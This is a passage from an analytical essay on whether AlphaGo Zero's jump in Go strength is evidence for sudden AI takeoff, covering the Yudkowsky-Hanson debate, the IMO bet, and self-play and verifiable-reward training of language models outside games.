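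Even when performance rises smoothly with computing power, it can jump from one year to the next. Suppose the teams in a field double their computing power every two years and gain 75 points a year, following the Hex formula. A newcomer then uses 1,000 times as much computing power as the previous leader. Its program is rated 1,500 points higher, equal to 20 years of progress at the earlier rate, without any new discovery. Someone who had measured the curve with small experiments could have predicted the result if they also knew how much computing power the newcomer would use. Such a jump is hard to repeat, because the next project would again have to exceed the leader's computing power by a huge factor.

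In Hex, the computing power needed to get beyond random play rose fourfold each time the board grew by one row and column. If that held beyond the sizes Jones tested, a 19-by-19 board would need about a million times as much computing power as a 9-by-9 one before training had any effect. Self-play in large games could therefore look useless to researchers with little computing power. Researchers had tried self-play in Go since the 1990s, but programs such as NeuroGo and RLGO never got beyond weak amateur play. These programs also used simpler methods, so hardware may not have been the only obstacle.

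Later work found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that such laws let researchers choose the best network size for a budget in advance. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero fell well below the best performance predicted by the curve in that paper. If the curve applies to much larger games, DeepMind could have trained stronger programs on the same budget by using networks up to 100 times larger. The larger games may be too different for the curve to apply, but the result is another sign that DeepMind had not found the most efficient way to use its training budget.

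### A rough division of the gain

The experiments allow a tentative breakdown of the 3,256 points between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Zero. The table adds AlphaGo's parts in one order, and a different order would change the shares. It also assumes that the gains from network design in DeepMind's experiment apply in full to the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero.

| Source of the gain | Points | Share |
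|---|---|---|
| Network that suggests moves, with search | 490 | 15 per cent |
| Value network | 470 | 14 per cent |
| Many machines instead of one for AlphaGo Fan | 250 | 8 per cent |
| Changes from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee | 600 | 18 per cent |
| Residual network | 600 | 18 per cent |
| Joint network | 600 | 18 per cent |
| Everything else up to AlphaGo Zero | 250 | 8 per cent |

About two-thirds of the gain comes from four identifiable ideas, and a little under a tenth from running AlphaGo Fan on many machines. The remaining quarter comes from a mix of changes. Between October 2015 and March 2016, for example, DeepMind enlarged its networks, trained them for longer, moved to faster chips, and trained the value network on better games. The new learning method, which is included in the last row, probably contributed more than that row shows, because it also produced the games used to train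 the residual and joint networks.

No single idea in the table added much more than 600 points, or three years of progress at the old rate. Other Go teams were already using networks to suggest moves, and residual networks came from outside Go. By this count, the jump came from several discoveries in quick succession. The whole combination of deep neural networks and tree search could be credited with most of the gain if it counts as one discovery, but researchers assembled it in stages, and the early stages already produced much stronger programs.

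Money probably affected the timing more than its share of the points implies. A team of one or two people might have found the same improvements, but would have been unlikely to find, combine and train them all in two years. If they had taken eight years, the program would have been just as strong but only a few years ahead of the old trend.

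## What AlphaZero implies about general AI

DeepMind's programs put computer Go about ten years ahead of its previous trend, mainly through a few ideas about neural networks and search. Using this jump to forecast general AI requires assuming that general AI will also come from a few widely useful ideas that one project combines before anyone else. Yudkowsky thinks the Go programs are evidence for this assumption. Hanson thinks they are almost no evidence for it, and Christiano and AI Impacts are closer to Hanson's view.

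### Yudkowsky's three lessons

In his October 2017 essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side of the 2008 debate. Go players had built up centuries of knowledge, including *joseki*, the standard sequences of opening moves in the corners. AlphaGo Zero used none of it and still played better than the programs that had learned from people. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to mean that such accumulated knowledge should stop an AI from improving rapidly in many fields at once.

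The ratings support the weaker conclusion that human knowledge was unnecessary, but that discarding it was not what made the programs strong. AlphaGo Master, which was first trained on human games, was only 327 Elo points behind AlphaGo Zero.

Human knowledge also reduces the amount of practice a player needs. When Yudkowsky posted the essay on the online forum LessWrong, one reader estimated that people have played about five trillion games of Go, a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero needed. The reader also estimated that a serious player gets through about 44,000 games in a lifetime, roughly a hundredth of AlphaGo Zero's total. Other readers explained that people need so few games because they also solve set problems and discuss their games with each other. AlphaGo Zero could do without this help because it could play practice games quickly and easily, but practice is often harder to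 get outside games.

Yudkowsky drew his second lesson from the simplicity of AlphaGo Zero, which needed only one network and one search algorithm. He had understood Hanson to expect that adapting AI to any field would take many components from many companies, so no single laboratory would get far ahead. If nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky wrote, the reason was either Google's special chips or DeepMind's skill in using existing ideas such as residual networks.

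Other teams did build it, and Facebook had a strong prototype within six months. Residual networks, which were among the largest contributions to AlphaGo Zero's strength, came from other researchers' work on image recognition. DeepMind borrowed them, as Hanson would expect, and they were general enough to work in Go with little change, as Yudkowsky would expect.

In chess, it is less clear that the simple design beat the specialised one. A commenter called gjm calculated that AlphaZero's four chips had about 5,000 times the processing power of Stockfish's processors. If each doubling was worth 20 Elo points, that much power would have added about 240 points to Stockfish's rating, more than AlphaZero's lead in the 2017 match. The calculation is crude, and Stockfish could not have run on Google's chips. But Stockfish's developers later improved it by adding a neural network to its conventional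 search, so combining the two approaches worked very well in chess.

The third lesson was how quickly AI can improve. Within two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind lost interest in human opponents. Human researchers achieved this by improving and simplifying the design, so Yudkowsky concluded that something like foom does not require self-improvement. The ratings support this, at least for a single game.

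Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo lacked whatever makes humans general. Hanson expected AI to develop slowly, one field at a time and with parts from a large market, even after someone had found that missing ingredient. Yudkowsky argued that if Hanson were right, AI without the ingredient should not be improving so quickly with so few parts. This argument assumes that rapid progress is harder to achieve in a narrow program than in a general one, and Hanson thinks the opposite.

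### Hanson's reply

Hanson had answered a similar claim in 2016, after AlphaGo. He calls innovation lumpy when a few big advances supply much of the gain. Innovation in single products can be lumpy, because a small team working in secret sometimes improves one greatly. Nations progress more steadily because they combine the work of many teams. An AGI would have to do nearly all the mental work in an economy, so Hanson compared it to a nation. He compared a Go program to a product, for which a large advance is not unusual.

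Suppose an economy depends on 100 equally important skills, and AI normally makes one year of progress in each of them every year. If AI makes ten years of progress in one skill while the other 99 continue as before, the average for that year is

(99 × 1 + 1 × 10) / 100 = 1.09 years

A graph of the average would barely show the jump. But the average would jump too if one idea improved all 100 skills at once. Hanson recognised that the dispute depends on this possibility. For one small team to overtake the world, its innovation would have to be far more general, and far lumpier, than past experience with software suggests. He did not rule this out, but he asked those who expected it to collect data on many software projects and show that some class of AI programs was different. A list of famous successes would not be enough, because it would leave out the ordinary projects.

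In 2017 he answered more specifically that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people. Computers sort lists far better than people, and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, makes better predictions in many fields. These tools had not brought human-level AI close. Hanson regarded AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, and did not expect it to be the last one anyone would need. Programmers solve most problems by combining tools in complicated ways, and the main difficulty is managing that complexity, so finding the last simple tool would not let its discoverer overtake everyone else.

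Hanson also estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records a similar view and his evidence that academic progress is not lumpy in any field, measured by citations per paper. One of his readers objected that citations mostly reflect university research and would miss advances that companies keep secret. AI's progress since then makes Hanson's timescale look much too long, but his argument about combining tools does not depend on it.

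Some readers thought Hanson was treating very different tools as alike. Earlier Go programs had combined many hand-made parts, and AlphaGo Zero got better results without them. If each new tool replaces more of the old combinations, the complexity that Hanson relies on will shrink. Another reader, more sympathetic to Hanson, thought AlphaGo Zero was only one example and wanted to see AI systems become steadily more capable for years without becoming more complicated.

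Readers also disagreed about whether the human brain supports Yudkowsky's view. One pointed out that humans never evolved a module for chemistry, and concluded that a single general ability must account for chemistry and much else. Another replied that a toolbox has no wardrobe-building tool either, but you can build a wardrobe by using several narrow tools together. The human ability to do chemistry could therefore come from one general ability or from many narrow ones combined.

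Language models later provided evidence for both sides. In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's essay and thought much of it also applied to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both used a standard transformer and a lot of computing power, and they beat many specialised programs without extra training for each task. A year later he judged that GPT-3 had been only a year or two ahead of everyone else.

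*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the two men's predictions from 2008 to 2013 and puts Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, an attempt to build AI by entering facts by hand, while Hanson had thought it promising. But Yudkowsky also expected AI designs to differ so much that an improvement to one would seldom help another, and he thought a desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind about as clever as a human's. Instead, most developers adopted the transformer, improvements spread between companies, and much of the progress came from growth in computing power. A simple, general design did come to dominate AI, much as AlphaGo Zero had led Yudkowsky to expect, but no single project had exclusive use of it.

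### AI Impacts' two conditions

AI Impacts lists "Awesome AlphaZero" among the arguments for expecting a jump around the arrival of AGI. The argument is that if AlphaZero was a discontinuity, similar technologies are unusually likely to produce more. AI Impacts had not investigated whether AlphaZero was one. It would take the argument seriously only if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity, on a measure that people had already been putting some effort into improving.

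The second condition excludes measures that jump only because nobody had tried to improve them. For example, a measure of how well a single program plays chess, shogi and Go would show a huge jump as soon as anyone built a program to play all three.

| Measure | Size of the jump | Earlier effort |
|---|---|---|
| Strength at Go | About ten years for the whole AlphaGo project, about six for its largest step | Decades of work, mostly by small teams |
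| Strength at chess | One or two years | Decades of intense competition |
| Strength at shogi | Unknown, plausibly several years | Long-running competition |
| Strength of self-taught chess programs | Probably large, but nobody has measured it | A few research projects |
| Number of classic board games that one method plays better than the best specialised programs | From one to three | Very little on this exact measure |

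Go comes closest to meeting both conditions, a substantial jump and "some prior effort". People had worked on it since the 1960s, but the jump counts as substantial only if the whole AlphaGo project is treated as a single advance. Chess clearly had the prior effort but not a substantial jump. The measures of generality may have had large jumps, but people had put little earlier effort into them.

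In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said he thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the AlphaGo jump. He argued that so much progress had been possible at Go because people had invested extremely little in programs that play it. DeepMind's small lead in chess, where the competition was stronger, fits this explanation, but two games are not much evidence.

Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks whether there was also a jump inside DeepMind, a question the company could answer better than anyone else. It also asks how many designs DeepMind tried and how good the second-best was. If unpublished versions had improved gradually, DeepMind's researchers could have seen the result coming. The public would still have had little warning, but the jump would be weaker evidence that a single discovery can suddenly transform AI capability.

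Even if Go meets both conditions, AI Impacts would not draw a strong conclusion from a single case. One jump among many AI trends raises the expected rate of jumps only a little, and it gives no reason to expect the next one at any particular point, such as the arrival of AGI. If Go does meet the conditions, AI Impacts would also trust the popular expectation of jumps more, even without a good explicit argument for them. This risks counting the same evidence twice, because AlphaGo is one reason the expectation is popular.

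### How much one striking case should count

A small calculation shows how much depends on the way someone came across the case. Suppose there are two possibilities. Either jumps are common, and each field of AI has a 20 per cent chance of a ten-year jump in a given decade, or they are rare, and the chance is 5 per cent. Suppose also that someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 that jumps are common, which is a probability of 20 per cent. Bayes' rule says

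new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if jumps are common / chance if they are rare)

If this person had named Go in advance, and AI's ability at Go had then jumped, the ratio would be 20/5 = 4. The odds would rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50 per cent.

But people who cite AlphaGo usually noticed it because it jumped. Had protein folding or translation jumped instead, they would have cited that. The relevant evidence is then that at least one field jumped, out of all the fields they might have cited. For n independent fields that each have a chance q of a jump,

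chance of at least one jump = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 30 fields, this is 99.9 per cent if jumps are common and 79 per cent if they are rare. The ratio between the two is now only 1.27, so the probability that jumps are common rises from 20 per cent to just 24 per cent.

| Evidence | Chance if jumps are common | Chance if jumps are rare | Ratio | New probability that jumps are common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
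| A jump in one field named in advance | 20% | 5% | 4.0 | 50% |
| At least one jump in 5 fields | 67% | 23% | 3.0 | 43% |
| At least one jump in 30 fields | 99.9% | 79% | 1.3 | 24% |
| Exactly one jump in 30 fields | 0.9% | 34% | 0.03 | Under 1% |
| Exactly five jumps in 30 fields | 17% | 1.2% | 14 | 78% |

Go had been a famous challenge for decades, so it was not an arbitrary choice, and the row with five fields may be closer to the truth than the row with 30. All the percentages depend on invented inputs, but the differences between the rows would remain with many other inputs.

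The last two rows show why a full count would be much more informative than a single example. If someone checked all 30 fields and found no jump except the one in Go, that would be strong evidence that jumps are uncommon. Hanson made this point in 2017 by analogy to terrorism: a big attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but every quiet day is slight evidence that they are becoming rarer, and over a long period the two may cancel out. AI Impacts' historical study includes only two AI trends, neither of which had a ten-year jump, and that is far too few to fill in the table.

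Suppose general AI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving with a jump if jumps are common in narrow fields, and a 5 per cent chance if they are rare. With the starting probability of 20 per cent that jumps are common, the overall chance is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 per cent. Updating that probability to 24 per cent raises the overall chance to 11 per cent, and updating it to 50 per cent raises the overall chance to 17.5 per cent.

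Hanson would put the 30 and the 5 much closer together, because he thinks that jumps in narrow fields average out in a system that does everything. If the two numbers were equal, jumps in games would not change the forecast for general AI, however many there were. Yudkowsky would put them further apart, because he thinks that jumps in narrow fields show how powerful a simple, general method can be. Most of their disagreement about AlphaGo Zero comes from this step, and more evidence from games can do little to resolve it.

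### EfficientZero

Agreeing on a forecast beforehand is one way to avoid choosing examples after the fact. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a new program based on MuZero, and tried to work out what each should have predicted. EfficientZero learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, or about two hours. Yudkowsky's first reaction was that the result, if true, contradicted Christiano's view at the frontier of research most relevant to AGI.

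MuZero learns only a little from each frame through its predictions of rewards, good moves and final results. EfficientZero also predicts its own internal description of the next screen, and training compares this prediction with the description it produces from the real screen. Each comparison involves hundreds of numbers, so the program learns more from every frame. Beth Barnes, another participant in the discussion, thought this was an obvious improvement and remembered people talking about it around 2018.

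EfficientZero's average scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous record for so little play. Yudkowsky pointed out that a ratio of scores is a poor measure of the size of an advance, and that a better one is how many frames the earlier program would need to do as well. The writer Gwern guessed that the most efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames as EfficientZero. Christiano accepted this as a rough figure but suspected the true one was higher. He guessed that the best methods had improved about fourfold and then twofold in the two previous years.

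On those guesses, the earlier trend was improvement by a factor of √(4 × 2) ≈ 2.8 a year. A fourfold gain equals 1.3 years of progress at that rate. It came after one year, so it was about four months ahead of trend. Even a tenfold gain would have been only about 1.2 years ahead.

Christiano also questioned how hard anyone had been trying. Even when MuZero was new, a small academic group held the record for learning from so few frames, and he thought that combining that group's method with MuZero's tree search would have beaten it. He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had spent as much effort on the problem and failed. Yudkowsky replied that if two years of neglect could explain a jump in Atari games, the research that leads to AGI might be just as neglected when its jump comes.

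Christiano agreed that his view depends on this not happening. He expected far more work to go into whatever leads to transformative AI than was going into language models in 2021, and far more work was going into language models than into learning Atari games quickly. He would have been surprised if EfficientZero had proved to be a crucial ingredient in making robots work. A large practical success from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would have seriously challenged his view.

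Christiano also objected to arguing from isolated events. Anyone who gives many events a 10 per cent chance should expect some of them to happen, so one such event does little to support a rival view. A rival who had given these events a higher probability in advance would gain more when one happened, but would lose credit each time progress was ordinary. Yudkowsky answered that many of Christiano's smooth trends also came from benchmarks with little commercial value, so the same standard weakens his evidence. Yudkowsky found it hard to offer forecasts of his own, since his view implies that most of the future is difficult to predict.

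### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one event on which their forecasts differed, an AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In this yearly contest, the best school-age mathematicians write proofs for six difficult problems. Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), the AI had to be built before the contest and succeed in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, under time limits like those for people. Christiano gave this less than an 8 per cent chance and Yudkowsky more than 16 per cent.

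Christiano separately gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He usually counted problem 6 as the hardest, but chose problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement).

The stake was reputation, which Christiano measured in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit of credit, because he had given the event twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain only log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano also committed to raising his probability of a hard, or fast, takeoff from about 30 per cent to about 50 if an AI won gold, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 per cent to about 40.

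By his numbers, a failure to win gold should have barely changed his estimate. If gold had an 8 per cent chance and would have raised his estimate from 30 to 50 per cent, then no gold should have lowered it to (30 − 0.08 × 50) / 0.92, or about 28 per cent.

In 2024 DeepMind's specialised mathematics systems solved four problems and scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal standard. However, experts had to translate the problems into formal language, and the computation took two to three days. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini solved five problems the following year within the 4.5-hour limit. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The contest's coordinators gave it 35 points, a gold-medal score.

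The question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, on the prediction site Manifold, would resolve to "yes" if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Christiano did, so Yudkowsky won. But the Gemini model did not solve problem 6, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was a combinatorics problem.

The 2025 IMO gold medal is better evidence about forecasters than about sudden jumps in capability. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, the coach of the American team. He rated the five problems the models solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50. In May, Gemini Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest, and DeepMind's 2024 system had solved one rated 40. The IMO usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one, so solving the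 five easier problems was just enough for gold. Epoch AI concludes that the main advance was in reliability, since the models proved all five without a logical gap and with only one submission.

Christiano had said in advance that the bet would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous, because there was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate and theorem proving had attracted little investment. He was testing his intuition about a field in which he had never worked. One reader of the bet believed that most deep-learning researchers would have given a probability even higher than Yudkowsky's 16 per cent. A forecast can be badly wrong without any break in the trend, as happened with the experts who thought that a Go victory was ten years away.

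Later results look steady if one counts only points. The best AI score rose from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025. The next year, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported a perfect 42 by a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote. That is one more problem each year. But scores cannot go above 42, and they do not reflect the change from days of computation with specialised systems to hours with a general-purpose model.

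The results also bear on Hanson's question of whether one project would get far ahead. In 2025 an OpenAI model solved the same five problems as Google's. According to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), the Chinese company Huawei also announced a perfect score in 2026, and the investor Deedy Das reported full marks when he gave that year's problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot. Yudkowsky won the bet on how soon AI would reach gold. But by the following summer at least six companies reportedly had models that could solve every problem, which is closer to the industry Hanson described than to a single project far ahead of the rest.

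## Whether self-play works outside games

Hanson thought that one innovation could carry a single project past the rest of the world only if it improved a great many skills at once. Self-play would be such an innovation if it did for science, engineering and business what it did for Go. But board games suit self-play unusually well, because they meet four conditions that few other activities meet together:

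- Practice is cheap and exact. A computer can work out instantly where any move leads, so AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games in three days.
- Every game has a definite result. The rules settle who has won, and no person has to judge the play.
- The opponent improves in step. A program that plays against itself always faces a player of its own strength.
- The moves are limited. A Go player never has more than 362 choices (the 361 points and a pass), and the network can rate all of them.

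Most real-world problems don't meet the first condition. A laboratory running 1,000 day-long experiments at a time would need more than 13 years to run as many experiments as AlphaGo Zero played games in three days. Even MuZero, which learned its own model of each game, needed more than ten years' worth of real play per game for its record Atari results.

Researchers have therefore concentrated on verifiable tasks, whose answers a computer can check automatically and reliably. The main examples are formal proofs and computer programs. A system can still practice easily and get definite results on these tasks, so they are good for studying what happens without an opponent or a short list of possible moves.

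### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, which DeepMind tried on the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, is the system most similar to AlphaZero outside games. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that works out what remains to be proved after each step and accepts a finished proof only if it is correct. But a proof has no opponent, and a single step can contain any expression a mathematician might write, so no network can rate all the options.

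Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains how the team filled these two gaps. In AlphaProof, a language model trained on existing text generates plausible steps, and the system uses AlphaZero's algorithm to search among them and learn from the results. Instead of playing an opponent, AlphaProof trained on problems of many levels of difficulty. Few were written in Lean, so the researchers trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million from ordinary language. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of formal statements at about 80 million, or about 80 for each original problem.

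AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements. It trained on every proof that Lean accepted, which prepared it for harder ones. A bad translation probably did little harm, because Lean still checked proofs correctly against the statement as written.

During the contest, AlphaProof also made up variations of each problem and trained on its proofs of them until it found a full solution. This let it work up to a hard problem through easier ones, much as AlphaZero reaches strong play by first playing weaker opponents. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems.

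AlphaZero's algorithm can work without an opponent and with an unlimited choice of moves, as it did in AlphaProof. But unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof depended on human knowledge, in the form of a pretrained language model and a million existing problems. Gemini won gold at the Olympiad a year later with proofs in ordinary language, so Lean was not essential there.

### Learning from checkable answers

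DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in 2025, learned to reason without studying human solutions. Despite the similar name, it learned in a very different way from AlphaGo Zero.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the general procedure, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several attempts at a problem. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. Developers usually train a model on worked examples first. DeepSeek skipped that stage and applied the rewards directly to a base model, which has only learned to predict text.

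That base model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics and code, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with random weights. The "zero" in R1-Zero therefore refers only to the missing worked examples.

The procedure also isn't self-play, because the model has no opponent. It works through problems that people have collected, and a problem does not get harder as the model gets better. This matters because many versions of the method compare attempts at the same problem with one another, and they learn nothing if all the attempts succeed or all fail. If each of eight attempts succeeds with probability p, then

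chance of a mixed result = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that eight attempts give a mixed result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 8 per cent |

In self-play, a program wins about half its games whether it is a beginner or a champion, without anyone having to choose its opponents. A model that trains on a fixed set of problems starts out unable to solve some of them and gradually learns to solve the others reliably.

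Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, observed this in a 7-billion-parameter maths model. They trained it for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. The share of training problems that it solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16 to 64 per cent. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 69 to 77 per cent, but its success rate on new problems stayed at about 72 per cent.

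### Models that set their own tasks

Outside games, a model usually has no opponent to play against. Researchers have tried to supply one by having a language model write problems as well as solve them. An earlier method, SPIN, had each version of a model compete with the previous one at imitating human examples. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that SPIN provably converges to those examples, so it can match them but not surpass them.

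*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses no human examples of this kind. One pretrained model invents small computer programs and then answers questions about them. It must work out a program's output for a given input, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that would turn a given set of inputs into a given set of outputs. Before a task is added to the training set, the computer runs the program to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same result. This run also provides the correct answer. Later systems extended the idea. In R-Zero, a problem-setter learns to write questions at the limit of what a solver can do, and in Agent0 the solver can also use software tools.

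| System | How it checks results | Source of challenges | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rules of the game | An opponent of equal strength | Random network |
| AlphaProof | Lean | Existing problems and its own variations | Pretrained language model |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Known answers and software tests | Existing problems | Pretrained language model |
| Absolute Zero | Running the code | Tasks it sets itself | Pretrained language model |

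A model learns less reliably from a problem-setter than from an opponent at Go. A Go program can beat its opponent only by playing better, so whatever makes it harder to beat is also worth learning. But a problem can be hard because it is badly written, in which case solving it may teach the model nothing.

According to the survey, training of this kind tends to collapse unless developers control both which tasks enter the training set and how the rewards relate to the truth. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested the two controls separately. In one set of experiments, a model proposed Python programs and predicted what they would print. In the other, it did the same in a tiny artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every expression in that language has one exact value, and the model had no earlier knowledge of it. Removing the filter on new tasks caused an irreversible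 collapse in both settings, whatever the reward. Giving the problem-setter access to the correct answers made things worse if the solver's reward did not depend on them.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied what goes wrong in long runs even when the proof checker, in this case Lean, never rewards a false proof. Most existing methods reward the problem-setter only for how often the solver succeeds. With this reward, the problem-setter gradually learned to produce statements that were merely convoluted. By the end of such a run, more than 80 per cent of its problems asked for a proof that at least one of several alternatives was true, and the solver had stopped improving.

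Their remedy was to have a third copy of the model judge each problem:

reward for a new problem = (1 − s) × g

Here s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeeded, and g is the judge's score for how clear the problem is and how relevant it is to a harder problem the solver has not yet solved. The first factor is set to zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30 per cent.

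Bailey and colleagues ran this method for 200 rounds on 3,323 problems, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in Lean. It solved more of them than a related model almost a hundred times larger, but it had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem, while the larger model had made four. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems is a fairer comparison. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's progress and estimated that self-play would level off 7 per cent higher. This is a real gain, but far from the unlimited improvement that is possible in principle with self-play. It also depended on human taste, since the researchers wrote the judge's instructions after reading many generated problems and noting their flaws.

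*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that a closed self-play loop cannot add information on its own. This is consistent with AlphaZero learning superhuman chess from only its own games, because the rules of chess already determine perfect play and supplied the result of every game. Training made what was implicit in the rules usable in play. A language model can similarly learn how programs behave by practising with a Python interpreter. That practice might also make it better at reasoning about other things, but it can't reveal the side effects of a new drug, because neither the model nor the interpreter contains information about them.

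When no computer can check the answer, developers often have another language model grade it. The survey points out that the judge's competence then limits the training. A Go program could hardly have surpassed every human if a strong amateur had decided who won each game.

### New ability or better use of old ability

Yue and colleagues started a long dispute by asking whether training on checkable answers gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using what it learned from human text. They allowed a model k attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

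chance of solving the problem = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Training can make a model much more useful while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises one chance to 90 per cent but lowers the other to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 2 to 45 per cent. With 128 attempts at each, the average chance of at least one success falls from 92 to 50 per cent.

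Real models followed this pattern when Yue and colleagues tested them. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them on every benchmark when both were allowed tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more than its trained counterpart within 128 attempts. The researchers read the base model's working for 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in a school mathematics test and found at least one valid solution to 24, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. Distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, did add new reasoning.

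Succeeding after enough attempts does not show that an ability was "already present". An untrained AlphaZero gives every legal move some probability, so with enough attempts it would play any brilliant game that the trained version plays, but that doesn't mean it can already play chess. Yue and colleagues recognise this problem, and answer that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which a computer can easily make. An untrained AlphaZero would not play a brilliant game of Go in a thousand attempts.

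Chen and colleagues questioned whether the test could detect new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can't improve its score with 256 attempts. But the training can make the model's solutions more alike, which lowers its score on other problems. The researchers found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more problems went from solved to unsolved, which hid the gain. They then focused training on problems the model had solved rarely or never.

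| | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| Standard training | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Training focused on unsolved problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

MATH-500 and AIME 2025 are both sets of competition problems. With standard training, the model scored below the base model on both when given 256 attempts per problem. With the new method, it matched or beat the base model throughout. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain is three problems. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each attempt would fail all 256 about 77 per cent of the time.

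To tell whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities, researchers need to know exactly what it learned beforehand. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled this by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories. In pretraining, the models saw only problems with two to ten steps. Reinforcement learning on more of these problems made the models more reliable but did not extend the range of problems they could solve in 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could occasionally solve, did extend that range, and the gains carried over to problems with up to 20 steps. Training on very hard problems worked less well.

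In a second experiment, the researchers varied the share of pretraining data made up of stories with an unfamiliar setting. When the share was 0.1 per cent or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the models' skills over to the new setting. At 1 per cent, it succeeded even on the longest problems. Reinforcement learning could therefore build well beyond what pretraining contained, but only if pretraining had included enough examples of the new setting.

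Combining known skills seems to follow the same rule, though the evidence conflicts. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that knew each part separately, but had never seen two joined together, did not improve at all. The paper acknowledges that earlier work found the opposite.

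*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for both sets of results. Reinforcement learning changes a pretrained language model's internal workings so little that a linear approximation predicts much of its behaviour. The model therefore improves fastest at what it already does fairly well. Hard problems can push it further, but after long training on them it starts to forget the easy ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise found that the training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

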